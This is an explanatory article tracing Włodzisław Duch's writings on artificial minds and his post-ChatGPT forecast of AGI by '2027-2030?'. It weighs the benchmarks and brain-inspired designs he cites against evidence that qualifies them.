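# Włodzisław Duch on the arrival of artificial general intelligence and the technological singularity

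## Duch's work and expectations before large language models, 1994 to 2022

Włodzisław Duch is a Polish researcher in neural networks, computational intelligence and cognitive science at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń. Since the early 1990s he has written and lectured on how to build an artificial mind, and more recently on when machines might match people. AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, and any forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on which definition the forecaster uses. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would far exceed the best people in nearly every intellectual task. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI-driven change becomes so fast that nobody can predict what follows.

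Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Duch gave specific years for the arrival of AGI only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. His earlier writings deal mostly with what a thinking machine would need and what researchers still lacked.

Duch came to the subject from computational physics. In October 1993 he gave the Polish Physical Society in Toruń a talk called "Improving on God: neural network models", and he developed his first popular essay on artificial minds from the notes. He later worked in his university's Department of Informatics, spent a sabbatical at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and joined the small community that began holding AGI conferences in 2008. With Ah-Hwee Tan and Stan Franklin he edited *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012), a set of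 expert commentaries in that community's journal.

### The inner life of computers

Duch's essay *Życie wewnętrzne komputerów* ("The inner life of computers", 1994) came out of the 1993 talk. In it he wrote that how the brain works was the one scientific problem whose solution would change civilisation in an entirely unpredictable way. This is close to the usual description of a singularity, though he did not use the word. He was writing about a science of thought and did not mention machines that improve themselves.

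Duch began by comparing the brain with computers. The human cortex has about 10 billion neurons, each linked to some 10,000 others, for a total of 100 trillion adjustable connections. Microprocessors of the day ran about a million times faster than neurons but had only a few million components, and even the most complex supercomputers fell short of the brain's complexity by a factor of millions. Duch doubted that a mind needed that much complexity. He pointed out that the Wright brothers flew without a full theory of bird flight, and that cars replaced horses without being built like them.

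Duch also thought intelligence could go beyond the human level. People can keep about seven items in mind at once, struggle to picture more than three dimensions, and take months to learn the multiplication table. Duch joked that God had done what he could and it was time to call in a professional. If engineers replaced the biological parts with electronic ones and kept a similar organisation, they could hope for a system, now called a superintelligence, that was millions of times faster than the brain and free of its biological limits. The argument depends entirely on the organisation staying similar.

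Duch warned against treating AI as only a matter of scale or the number of parameters, although he granted that scale was crucial for some problems. He also thought the machine had to learn. In the classical approach, people wrote out knowledge by hand as logical rules, and by an estimate he cited, common sense would take about 100 million of them. He thought it more natural to use adaptive systems, which adjust their internal parameters until they give the right responses and form an internal picture of the world in the process.

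His own group's model, Feature Space Mapping, did this on a very small scale. The researchers gave it 76 short sentences, such as "the horse has hooves", that described 16 animals using 13 features of size, anatomy and behaviour. Each animal name and each feature had its own dimension, 29 in all, and each animal had a location in that space. Each new sentence moved animals with shared features closer together. When the researchers projected the locations onto a plane, the animals formed natural groups, much like those people form in psychological tests.

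Duch inferred that texts contain knowledge about how symbols relate to one another, and that a system that absorbs those relations can produce apt associations without any rules of grammar. The passage looks prescient now that LLMs exist, but it was far from a forecast of them. His example covered only sixteen animals, not a whole language, and he distinguished this kind of intuition from step-by-step reasoning, which he thought required something more.

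The essay gives a date for only one machine, a neural supercomputer with a billion connections that a research institute in Berkeley had announced for 1995. Duch expected it to reduce errors in recognising speech and handwriting to the human level. He gave no date for artificial minds, and ended the essay by wondering how long human thought would go without a competitor.

In *Towards Artificial Minds* (1994), Duch told Poland's first national conference on neural networks that the ultimate goal of neural modelling was to build the artificial mind. He presented the symbolic and neural approaches as complementary and proposed a "Floating Gaussian Model" to combine them. Its neural side would learn from data and organise its own knowledge, while its symbolic side would learn from general laws and retrieve facts by searching. His abstract gives no timetable for reaching the goal.

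In *Computational physics of the mind*, a paper from the same period, Duch disagreed with the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that ordinary computation could not explain thought and that science needed new physics. Duch calculated that the brain's 100 trillion synapses, at up to 100 operations a second each, perform up to about 10 quadrillion operations a second, which he considered enough to account for human memory and cognition. He thought the difficulty lay in explaining the "overall organization" of dozens of large structures with different anatomy and functions. He wrote that it was unclear which direction modellers should take at the level where mind-like properties appear.

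This partly explains why he offered no dates. A forecaster who takes hardware to be the bottleneck can predict a year by extrapolating computing power until it matches an estimate for the brain, but there is no comparable trend to extrapolate for organisation.

### The articon

In *Quo Vadis Computational Intelligence?*, Duch and Mandziuk (2004) outlined a path to intelligent systems, without giving a date for reaching them, and collected experts' comments on the hardest problems. Duch later cited the paper for its discussion of how to get from neurons to brains and then to societies. He summarised the idea as a network of networks. The standard model neuron, with one threshold and a few weights, was too simple as a basic unit, so designers should perhaps start with larger circuits that have richer internal states and stack them in levels.

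A year later, in *Brain-Inspired Conscious Computing Architecture* (2005), Duch described a specific design called the "articon", short for artificial consciousness. It borrows a design idea from the brain without copying the biology. An articon has many modules, with separate ones for sensing, movement and memory. An incoming signal makes the modules that match it resonate. The strongest patterns enter a small working memory that every other module can read, and associations then carry the system from one state to the next. Another module puts these states into words.

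Duch gave the example of a rat tasting an unfamiliar food. The taste triggers a search of the rat's memory, which brings back bad associations, and the rat spits the food out while its whole body reacts. This process leaves a distinctive pattern in working memory. Duch argued that if the rat could comment on that pattern, it would report a feeling, and that an articon in its place would have to do the same, because its comments would describe its own real physical states.

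The philosopher John Searle raised the obvious objection with his "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Duch replied that the experiment can only give a negative result, since an observer placed inside a human brain would find no understanding there either. He argued that understanding depends on "the organization of the system, rather than the elementary unit". This is the basis for his view that a mind does not depend on the material it is made of.

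Duch argued that articons could not run on ordinary machines, which change their state by stepping through instructions, and needed hardware that sustains continuous, interacting states. He saw silicon models of analog neurons as a possible starting point and left open how far digital technology could imitate the rest. He also distinguished intellectual understanding, which he thought even rule-based expert systems could capture to a large degree, from experiential understanding, which depends on shared feeling. The hardware requirement applied to experiential understanding, while AGI as defined above requires only intellectual understanding, so the requirement alone was not a reason to expect a long wait for AGI. Duch was vague about timing in the paper, writing that brain prostheses might arrive in the "not so distant future" and a robot with a brain identical to a human one in a "distant"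 one.

### Intelligence as a matter of degree

Duch's definition of intelligence came out of an argument about the name "computational intelligence", a label for neural networks, fuzzy logic and evolutionary methods. In *What is Computational Intelligence and what could it become?*, the preprint of a 2007 chapter, he reviewed the journals and textbooks that used the label and judged the field "more a bag of tricks than a solid branch of science". He proposed defining it by the problems it addresses, those "for which there are no effective computational algorithms". Either nobody can formulate a procedure for them, as with understanding speech, or the known procedures take too long to be practical.

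Strictly, this defines a branch of computer science. But he also described its subject as problems that require intelligence, which suggests defining intelligence as the ability to solve problems for which no effective algorithm is known. This definition has a weakness, because a trained neural network also runs an algorithm. "No effective algorithm is known" therefore has to mean that nobody could have written out the solution beforehand, and the set of such problems shrinks as methods improve.

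Because the problem matters rather than how it is solved, a system may use any method, whether or not it has a biological model, and any material that can carry the method out. A system may also solve some of these problems and fail at others. Duch already placed chess programs in the superhuman category, while machines lagged far behind animals in perception. On this view, no single line separates unintelligent from intelligent machines, and the arrival of AGI depends on how many abilities one requires and at what level.

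In *Architektury kognitywne, czyli jak zbudować sztuczny umysł* ("Cognitive architectures, or how to build an artificial mind"), a review from about 2008, Duch took up a measure from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, the number of tasks or whole professions that a program can fully automate. Duch observed that not everyone can learn to drive, so in that one respect self-driving vehicles had reached a higher level of intelligence than some people. He described AGI in similar terms, as systems that can master a whole class of related problems, for instance by learning new games after chess, which is a much lower bar than matching people at everything.

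Cognitive architectures are computer models that try to combine memory, learning and reasoning in one system. Duch, Oentaryo and Pasquier (2008), in *Cognitive Architectures*, asked how useful they were for AGI and thought they might supply blueprints for it. Duch presented the work at the first AGI conference, in Memphis in March 2008, and the programme, AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Conference*, also lists him on the closing panel about the field's future. According to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the subject, many in this minority field saw AGI as simply the original AI, with a "G" added to set it apart from work on single problems, but mainstream researchers did not widely share their perspective.

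Duch was pessimistic about how soon human-level systems would arrive. In his 2007 chapter he imagined a superintelligence that would protect people from birth and help them make wise decisions. He called it a utopia worth dreaming of, but added that "we are still very far from this level". He pointed to Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, among other works, for speculation on the topic. The more immediate challenge, which a panel of experts had set in 1998, was to build an artificial rat that could survive in a hostile environment. A human-like system able to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse convincingly as a human, might come next.

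Duch was harsher in the Polish review, writing that AI had completely failed the hopes placed in it despite steady progress in many areas. He saw the widest gap in conversation and language understanding, where LLMs later made their breakthrough. He wrote that chatbots still matched questions to templates, a technique he dated back more than half a century. Cyc, a hand-built encyclopedia of common sense, had taken over 600 person-years of work, with unimpressive results. He did not know whether cognitive architectures on conventional computers could ever match the brain. He came closest to a timetable when discussing narrower systems. An artificial super-expert on the chemistry of the cell had to arrive in the near future, he wrote, because the subject had become too complex for humans to understand, and car makers were promising to replace professional long-distance drivers within a decade.

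### "It may not be that long"

Duch's tone had changed by the time he spoke to the Polish Press Agency about computer chips modelled on the brain. In that undated interview, published by Science in Poland as *Systems modelled on the brain are the future of artificial intelligence*, he said that the most complex of these systems were approaching the complexity of a chimpanzee's brain, and that the human brain was no longer so far away. Robots of the future, "and not a far future", would learn from experience and behave as individually as people do. Real emotions would need a more advanced model of the inner world, but "we are on the right track". He was speaking to a journalist, and these remarks are hard to reconcile with his earlier argument, since a chip may approach a brain in complexity and still lack its organisation.

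He went further in a December lecture on AI, neurotechnology and human development, which the same agency covered in Science in Poland's *Professor Włodzisław Duch*. The year is uncertain, but 2020 or 2021 seems most likely because the article looks back to 2020 and ahead to job losses by 2025, and does not mention ChatGPT. Duch said the road to "Humanity+", a society of technologically enhanced people, "is full of dangers, but it may not be that long". He was referring to people who couple their brains to machines, not to AGI, and much of the lecture dealt with implants, brain stimulation and decoding brain signals.

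Duch spoke more briefly about AI as an independent force. The reporter paraphrases him as saying that growing understanding of perception and language could lead to autonomous AI. Science in Poland then quotes him directly: "The evolution of thought will move to multidimensional worlds beyond our understanding", and AI systems "will quickly learn from each other". In the first remark, he returns to his 1994 complaint that human imagination stops at three dimensions. The second suggests a way for progress to speed up, though he did not develop it into an argument or say how fast that progress might be. No known forecast by Duch from before ChatGPT gives a year for human-level AI.

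## After ChatGPT: how his estimate became "2027-2030?"

In about 2008, Duch thought the gap between people and machines was widest in conversation and understanding language. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and on 5 June 2023 he gave a colloquium on the new systems at the University of Warsaw's physics faculty. Duch (2023) wrote in the talk's abstract, *Current state and future prospects of artificial intelligence*, that language models could by then handle questions in any field, come up with ideas and do very well in final university examinations.

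He was bolder in an interview with mk_thisisit, a Polish YouTube channel. The interview is undated, but he mentioned that medical AI had shown more empathy than doctors. Ayers and colleagues published a well-known result of that kind in April 2023, so he probably spoke after that. TubeGraph, a website of machine-made video summaries, has a written account of the interview, but it is weak evidence for his exact words. According to that account, AI had overtaken people in chess and excelled at poker and Diplomacy, which requires understanding and deceiving opponents. Some people already called it "super artificial intelligence", though whether Duch used the label himself is unclear. He expected developers to build artificial brains that would plan, criticise their own plans and look for tools to carry them out.

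Duch does not claim in any of this that AGI had arrived. He had already classed chess programs as superhuman in 2007. Because he treats intelligence as a matter of degree, each new superhuman skill adds to the list without settling how many would be enough for AGI.

In spring 2024 Duch gave two lectures that each ended by asking where things were heading. In the Gdańsk lecture, *Jak w inteligentny sposób wykorzystać sztuczną inteligencję?* (2024) ("How to use artificial intelligence intelligently"), he quoted Lewis Carroll's line about having to run as fast as one can to stay in the same place, and asked whether people were really running. He also listed computers that perform between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations a second. In the 1990s he had estimated that the brain performs up to about 10¹⁶, which would make these machines at least a hundred times faster. Hardware was no longer a reason to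 expect a long wait, although he had always thought organisation was the harder problem.

Duch gave the other lecture, *Zrozumieć, jak działa mózg* (2024) ("Understanding how the brain works"), at the Nencki Institute of Experimental Biology on 22 May. He called understanding how the brain works the greatest challenge in science. He also put conscious, intelligent digital beings on the agenda, followed by a question mark.

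His course slides, *Sztuczna Inteligencja Tendencje 2025* ("Artificial intelligence: trends 2025"), come closer to a forecast. The newest papers he listed there date from June 2025. A slide near the end has the heading "Kiedy AGI?" ("When AGI?") and no text. On the next slide, Duch wrote that within a few years AI systems would be more intelligent than their users in many respects, and would first advise people and eventually replace them. He probably wrote that slide earlier than the rest, because on it he calls Mustafa Suleyman the head of Inflection AI, a post Suleyman left in March 2024. Being more intelligent "in many respects" is also a much weaker condition than matching people across the full range of tasks.

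### The slide of 23 October 2025

Duch's earliest known public statement to give a year for AGI is a lecture slide from 23 October 2025. One line reads "AGI = Artificial General Intelligence 2027-2030?". The slide lists ASI below that line, without a date.

Duch spelled out the abbreviation "AGI" but did not define the term. He gave no probability for the 2027-2030 range and did not explain how he arrived at it. The question mark may express doubt about the years or about AGI itself. He may also have been repeating a range he had seen elsewhere.

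The missing definition matters most. In about 2008, Duch had asked only that an AGI master a whole class of related problems. LLMs had arguably done that well before October 2025, so a range starting in 2027 makes sense only if he now meant something more demanding. He may have hinted at what he meant four weeks later in *From calculators to digital intelligent beings* (2025), his slides for a lecture in Warsaw, where he wrote that AI "cannot be perfect, but it can be better than humans in all domains". Such an AI would be at least an AGI, but he was describing a possibility, and he did not always go so far. In *Superhuman AI and science factories* (2025), his slides for a pharmaceutical conference in Poznań a few days before the Warsaw lecture, the same sentence ends at "better than humans", without "in all domains".

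Without a probability, nobody can say what would prove him wrong. AGI arriving in 2033 would count heavily against him if he was nearly certain it would come by 2030, but not if he thought the chance was even.

Duch did not always include the range in his lectures. On 15 December 2025 he spoke to the UNESCO Chair on the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Warsaw. The agenda in his slides, *Artificial intelligence and the future of science* (2025), includes superintelligence and exponential growth, but the text of the slides gives no year for AGI. The abstract of his 16 March 2026 lecture, *Czego możemy się nauczyć o mózgu z modeli AI* (2026) ("What we can learn about the brain from AI models"), does not give one either. In it, Duch wrote that all important scientific achievements would soon be possible only in cooperation with AI agents. Both lectures were on other subjects,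 so omitting the range does not mean he retracted it, and there is no sign that he changed it.

He also used other time frames in this period. In Poznań he wrote that the world would be very different in five years. In November, December and the following May he told audiences that in less than a decade AI agents should complete a large fraction of the tasks that take people days or weeks. METR, an independent evaluator, made that projection only for software tasks, a restriction Duch left out. The projection is compatible with AGI by 2030 but does not imply it, since "less than a decade" from 2025 could also mean 2034.

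In *AI in Science, Medicine and Society*, his slides for a medical symposium in May 2026, Duch listed a *Nature* article from that February by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues. Its title asks whether AI already has human-level intelligence, and its subtitle is "The evidence is clear". Duch did not say whether he agreed. If he did, AGI by his own standard had arrived before his 2027-2030 range began.

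### What changed his mind

Duch has explained the change only briefly. In his course slides he wrote that a few years earlier the current level of AI had seemed unreachable, and that the future was running towards us. He was more specific in the March 2026 abstract, where he wrote that brains may be the most complex structures in the known universe, but that they need this complexity to sustain life, not to produce a mind. He said people had known this since programs surpassed humans in chess, Go and many other games, and then mastered language well enough to pass the Turing test.

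This is a stronger version of something he already believed. In 1994 he doubted that a mind needed the brain's full complexity, but he had only small models and an analogy with aeroplanes to support him. Language models gave him a working example in the area where he had thought machines were weakest. This is probably why he became willing to give specific years on a slide, though he does not make that connection himself.

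He also wrote *AI – High Time for a Wake-Up Call!* (2025), a four-page popular article for the magazine of the Polish Academy of Sciences. The title suggests that he thought the public was responding too slowly, but it does not show why he chose 2027 or 2030.

### The test results he showed

Duch's slides from the weeks after the October lecture illustrate the evidence behind his optimism. He relied most often on GPQA, a set of 448 very difficult multiple-choice science questions that people cannot easily answer by searching the web. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right with more than half an hour of web access, and specialists who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject got 65% to 74%. Duch's slides listed GPT-5 at 85.6% on 17 and 18 November 2025, Gemini 3 at 91.9% on 21 November, and Gemini 3 Deep Think at 93.8% by 15 December. The best score in his May 2026 slides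 was 95.5%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These figures are good evidence that models can recall and apply more science in an examination than most scientists can. They are weaker evidence of research ability, which requires deciding which questions are worth asking and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong.

A second result came from the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, in which teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems. Teams from 139 universities competed, and the best solved 11. Duch credited GPT-5 with all 12. It solved 11 on the first attempt and the last on the ninth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, including one that defeated every human team. In the abstract for the December lecture, *Live SEMINAR UNESCO Chair on the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Duch generalised from such results, writing that in September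 2025 frontier models had surpassed humans in several programming and mathematical competitions. Unlike most professional work, contest problems are short and precisely stated, and a judge can check each answer at once.

He acknowledged that most benchmarks do not show the real value of AI models, and turned to GDPval, a test based on real work from 44 occupations. Judges compare a model's output with that of experts who average 14 years' experience. On 220 tasks, they preferred GPT-5.2's work 60% of the time and rated it at least as good 74% of the time. On a slide headed "Do you really want a human doctor?", Duch also cited a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) with 50 physicians. The physicians' median score for diagnostic reasoning was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

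Duch sometimes claimed more than the data supported. In Poznań he told his audience that GPT-3 had written philosophical answers that even experts could not distinguish from those of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His own slides from Warsaw that week give the results. Participants had to pick Dennett's real answer from five, four of them written by GPT-3, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Ordinary participants were right 24% of the time, and the 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time. An expert error rate of about half was remarkable in 2023, but the experts could often tell which answer was Dennett's.

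### The exceptions he named

At the end of the December lecture, Duch wrote that benchmarks were reaching saturation, where scores are too high for a test to separate good models from better ones. The exceptions he named were "superhard" problems in mathematics and science, Humanity's Last Exam, and ARC-AGI.

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles in which a solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version. This low score helps explain why Duch treated the test as an exception, but it is too old to show how the newest models do.

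Duch had already described FunSearch in his course slides. This 2023 system pairs an LLM with a program that evaluates its proposals. It found larger cap sets, which are collections of points with no three on a line, than any mathematicians had known. He presented this as the first discovery made with LLMs on an established open problem in mathematics. The method works only where a computer can score each attempt.

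Results in other sciences are harder to judge than those in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof but hypotheses need testing in the real world. Among the systems Duch presented in December was Kosmos, an "AI scientist" that reads about 1,500 papers in a run and writes a report of its discoveries. He cited an estimate that a long run was equivalent to six months of research. About 79% of the statements in its reports were accurate, so a scientist using one would still have to check it for errors.

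Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects, have risen steadily. In November 2025 Duch gave the best score as 37.5%, compared with 4.6% for an earlier model. By May 2026 the best score on his list was 53.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic and OpenAI have released much stronger models since, so this figure is probably out of date.

### Paid work and AI's mistakes

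The Remote Labor Index is a better guide to whether AI can replace people, as Duch expected it eventually would. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, in the same month that Duch showed his slide. Two months later he cited a figure of 74% from GDPval, and the gap shows how much these scores depend on the choice of tasks.

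If AGI is defined by paid remote work, it had clearly not arrived when Duch wrote down his range. But the figure applies to the agents of October 2025, and later ones may do much better.

At the end of 2025, the Polish data scientist Przemysław Biecek organised a vote on the year's most spectacular AI blunder. He wanted to counter the popular story that AGI will soon arrive, do every task better than people, and have will, consciousness and agency. Biecek, who describes himself as something of a pragmatist, argues that algorithms have a growing influence on people's lives and that people can learn much from their mistakes.

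Duch has an answer to part of Biecek's objection. He never expected AI to be free of errors, only better than people. In the March 2026 abstract, he wrote that the largest models behave much like people, in that they make mistakes, confabulate and have prejudices, but also have intuition and imagination. A collection of AI blunders does not refute that view, because anyone could make a similar collection for human professionals. His definition of intelligence also does not require will or consciousness, but he does not rely on that distinction. In December 2025 he listed agency and consciousness among the "mind-like" features of AI agents, so he would probably dispute this part of the objection too.

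His answer is less convincing about mistakes that people would not make. Nearly all the results Duch showed measure how often a model succeeds, not how badly it fails. The severity of those failures would matter a great deal to an employer who wanted to replace a worker.

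## Why he thinks ideas from the brain speed progress up

Duch's optimism rests on test scores and on his view that AI advances quickly when developers borrow design ideas from brains and minds and run them on machines without a brain's limits. He has not set out this argument in one place, so readers have to piece it together from lecture slides, two lecture abstracts and his older papers on language. The slides often give a claim without the reasoning behind it.

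### Association

Duch treats an LLM as a machine for association, the quick, effortless thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. Duch models association as spreading activation, in which an active concept partly activates the concepts linked to it.

Suppose a doctor's note mentions a cough and a fever, and each starts with an activation of 1. In a small network with invented weights, "cough" passes 0.5 to "pneumonia" and 0.4 to "asthma", while "fever" passes 0.4 to "pneumonia". This gives "pneumonia" an activation of 0.9 and "asthma" 0.4. "Pneumonia" then passes 60% of its activation to "chest X-ray", which reaches 0.54, and "asthma" passes half to "inhaler", which reaches 0.2. If the network drops everything below 0.3, it loses "inhaler" but keeps "pneumonia" and "chest X-ray" active, even though the note mentioned neither.

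Duch worked on this method with researchers at a children's hospital in Cincinnati. In *Towards Understanding of Natural Language* (2007), he and his co-authors argued that a long list of numbers, one for each concept, can serve as a snapshot of brain activity. Duch, Matykiewicz and Pestian tried this on short hospital discharge summaries in *Neurolinguistic Approach to Natural Language Processing with Applications to Medical Text Analysis* (2008). Their program found medical concepts in each summary and added related ones from medical reference databases. To stop the lists from growing too fast, it kept only the additions that helped sort the documents into groups. Both grouping and classification became significantly more accurate.

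The hospital also patented a version of the method, with Duch as one of seven inventors. *Processing Text with Domain-Specific Spreading Activation Methods* (Pestian et al., 2019), a later application in the same patent family, describes a program that assigns billing codes. It finds "pneumonia" in a note, adds linked concepts such as coughing, fever and chest X-rays until the weights fall below a threshold, and picks the code for the concept with the highest weight. If it cannot determine a code, it queries a specialist and stores the answer.

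Duch sees the same process in transformers, the design behind most LLMs, which Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. For each token, the "attention" step scores how relevant other tokens are, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes information from those tokens into the vector in proportion to their weights. In "the river burst its bank", suppose "river" scores 2 for relevance to "bank" and "the" scores 0. If those were the only two tokens, the standard formula would give "river" 88% of the weight and "the" 12%, so the vector for "bank" would shift away from the word's financial meaning. Duch calls generative AI "spreading activation networks, binding relevant information", and cites his 2007 paper and the patent on the same slide.

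The comparison works as a general picture of how context brings out one meaning of a word, but the mechanisms differ. The medical program used links that people had stored in a database, whereas a transformer calculates new attention weights for each text. Attention moves information only between tokens in the text, so an association with something the text does not mention, like the X-ray above, has to come from what the model learned in training.

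The brain also suppresses alternative meanings. In *Neurocognitive Informatics Manifesto*, Duch (2009) described how the brain networks for a word's different meanings compete, with context strengthening one and inhibiting the rest, so that people do not even think of the other meanings. Attention weights compete only in that they share a fixed total.

The manifesto also raises a problem for his wider argument. In it, Duch doubted that texts alone contained enough information for a system without a body to understand meaning fully. He called bringing language software closer to the brain "ultimately the only certain way to human-level competence in this area". He knew of a statistical model that could reliably predict the next word and thought it captured part of how people anticipate words, but he considered such algorithms a poor approximation of the brain processes involved. LLMs came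 from next-word prediction on a far larger scale. If LLMs resemble the brain, Duch noticed this after others had built them, so the resemblance is weak evidence that ideas from the brain sped up the work.

### Reasoning as guided search

An association is the first thing that comes to mind, and it may be wrong. Duch therefore defines thinking as "reasoning based on search guided by associations". Associations bring up steps that look promising, and reasoning consists of trying those steps and checking the results.

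He lists three ways to make an LLM do this. One puzzle that shows the difference asks for 24 from the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each once. With a chain of thought, the model writes out one line of steps and carries on even if the first step was bad. With a tree of thoughts, it tries several first steps, judges which look promising and goes back when one fails. A graph of thoughts, which Duch describes as "like human reasoning", also lets it combine results from different branches. If one branch has found 13 − 9 = 4 and another 10 − 4 = 6, the model can multiply the results to get 24.

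A second model can score each step so that the search drops weak lines of reasoning early. Duch credited OpenAI's o1, a model from September 2024 that reasons at length before answering, with a "huge improvement" on problems that need complex reasoning.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, reported that reasoning models failed on complex versions of four puzzles. Duch replied, "No problem, time to write an algorithm". This fits his definition of intelligence as solving problems for which no effective algorithm is known, since a program can solve the rest. But the model still has to recognise that it is facing a puzzle that an algorithm can solve, and write a correct program.

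Search with rules of thumb is one of the oldest methods in AI, and its inspiration comes more from psychology and logic than from neuroscience. Duch says that associative models need "Good Old-Fashioned AI". It is unclear how much search a system needs once its associations are good enough. Duch called it "shocking news" that a transformer with 270 million parameters had reached grandmaster level in chess by choosing each move in a single step. However, that network had learned from the evaluations of a conventional chess engine, so the search had taken place before training.

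### Practice without human examples

A system that learns only by imitating people has trouble getting far beyond them. Duch's main example of a way around this comes from Go. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, a search explored those moves, and the outcomes trained the network to suggest better ones.

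Duch put the best human Go players at 3,600 to 3,860 on the Elo rating scale, and KataGo, a later program, more than 1,400 points higher. Taken literally, a gap of 1,400 points means the program would win about 3,000 games for every one it lost. Duch concluded that human knowledge had become irrelevant in Go and even made AI less competent. He asked, "Can we do it in other domains?"

Duch saw an answer in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model tries a mathematics problem many times, the program marks the results, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Duch also cited Absolute Zero, a 2025 system that sets its own programming tasks and runs code to check the answers. It beat models that had practised on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people. The "zero data" label applies only to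 this stage of training, because the researchers began with a language model already trained on human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero needed no such prior training.

The method also depends on a reliable checker. In his June 2025 slides, Duch presented Intuitor, which has no checker and instead rewards a model for high confidence in its answers. He called this approach scalable and suited to any subject. Its weakness is that a model can have high confidence in a wrong answer.

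Reinforcement learning has roots in research on how animals learn, so Duch can fairly count it as an idea from brains and minds. But its advantage over people comes from playing millions of games in a short time, which no brain can do.

### Three designs that borrow from the brain

Duch presented three newer designs in December 2025 under the heading "Beyond transformers – brain inspirations". These designs are the best test of his argument because their developers set out to borrow from the brain.

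*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Wang and colleagues, describes a network with only 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large LLM. One module plans slowly and abstractly while another works out details quickly, imitating how the brain processes information on several timescales. After training on about 1,000 examples per task, the network solved hard Sudoku puzzles, found the best paths through large mazes, and did well on ARC-AGI, the puzzles with unfamiliar rules. If its brain-like structure made this possible, the results would strongly support Duch's view that ideas from the brain speed up progress.

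ARC Prize, the organisation behind those puzzles, tested the model on tasks that the researchers had not seen. According to samot-gc's summary, *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, it scored 32% on the first version, which was impressive for a model of its size. It scored 2% on the harder second version, which ARC Prize does not consider meaningful progress in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

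In that analysis, published on 15 August 2025, ARC Prize also tested the design's components and found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well as the two-level structure. Most of the benefit came from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back to it to improve it repeatedly, especially during training. The model had also largely memorised solutions to the specific tasks in the evaluation. The figure of 1,000 examples needs qualifying too, because the researchers made up to 1,000 variants of each ARC puzzle by rotating it, reflecting it or swapping its colours. ARC Prize found that 300 variants would have been enough.

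Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, went further and made the system smaller and better by removing the hierarchy, the idea taken from the brain. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters and repeatedly improves its answer. It scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the second, ahead of the brain-inspired original and most LLMs of the time.

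*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) supports one part of Duch's case. It compares five designs over 16 steps. The designs that repeatedly process their own internal state got steadily closer to the solution, while the others stayed at more than 30 wrong cells. The brain also has many feedback loops, so this repetition is arguably brain-like, though the same could be said of any program that checks its work and tries again.

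The model also learned a narrow skill. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), a copy trained on standard 9×9 Sudoku grids fully solved about 64% of them but none of the much easier 4×4 grids, though a person who understood the rules could solve both sizes.

There is less evidence about the other two designs. In the Continuous Thought Machine, which the company Sakana AI introduced in May 2025, each artificial neuron processes a history of the signals it has received, not only the latest ones. The network stores information in how closely its neurons' activity is synchronised, and it can stop early on easy problems. Duch wrote that it performs complex reasoning tasks "at human level in biologically plausible way", but gave no figures.

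Pathway's Dragon Hatchling is a language model that imitates a network of neurons which influence only their neighbours. Its connections change by Hebbian learning, which strengthens the links between neurons that are active together. According to Instytut Informatyki UWr's *Jan Chorowski* (2025), an announcement of a talk by one of the model's developers, attention emerges from these local interactions. Duch found it interesting that the model learns while it reasons, but he has called this work "very speculative". No leading commercial model is publicly known to use any of the three designs.

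### Machines without a brain's limits

Duch's argument ends with how machines differ from brains. An expert needs years to train a successor, but a company can copy a trained network's parameters in minutes, and Duch expects robots and AI systems to learn quickly from each other. Engineers can also choose faster or more efficient hardware. In May 2026, Duch remarked that his phone could translate live between 13 languages on 1 watt, while his brain needed 20 watts. His brain was also doing many other things, so the comparison overstates the phone's advantage in efficiency.

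Duch thinks developers can leave out most of biology because, as he claimed in his March 2026 abstract, a mind does not need the brain's complexity. The announcement of another lecture that month, University of Białystok's *Lecture by Prof. Włodzisław Duch, PhD* (2026), attributes that complexity mainly to the metabolism of cells. On this view, engineers can take just a few principles from the brain, such as association and guided search.

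The successes he cites in games and language show that those abilities do not need a brain's complexity, but other abilities still might, and the largest LLMs are hardly simple. The argument also weakens his case for the brain as a source of ideas, because the better machines do without copying biology, the less reason there is to expect the next advance to come from it. In his 2025 course slides, Duch suggested that diffusion methods, among others, might soon replace transformers, and he traces diffusion to statistical physics.

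### How much progress comes from new algorithms

The reasoning models that Duch describes as inspired by cognition, such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are large transformers trained first on huge amounts of text and then with reinforcement learning. Neural networks and reinforcement learning both draw partly on research on brains and animals, so he is right in the broad sense that such research has contributed to progress in AI. But there is little support for the narrower claim that ideas recently borrowed from neuroscience produced the gains of the past few years, which scale and reinforcement learning explain better.

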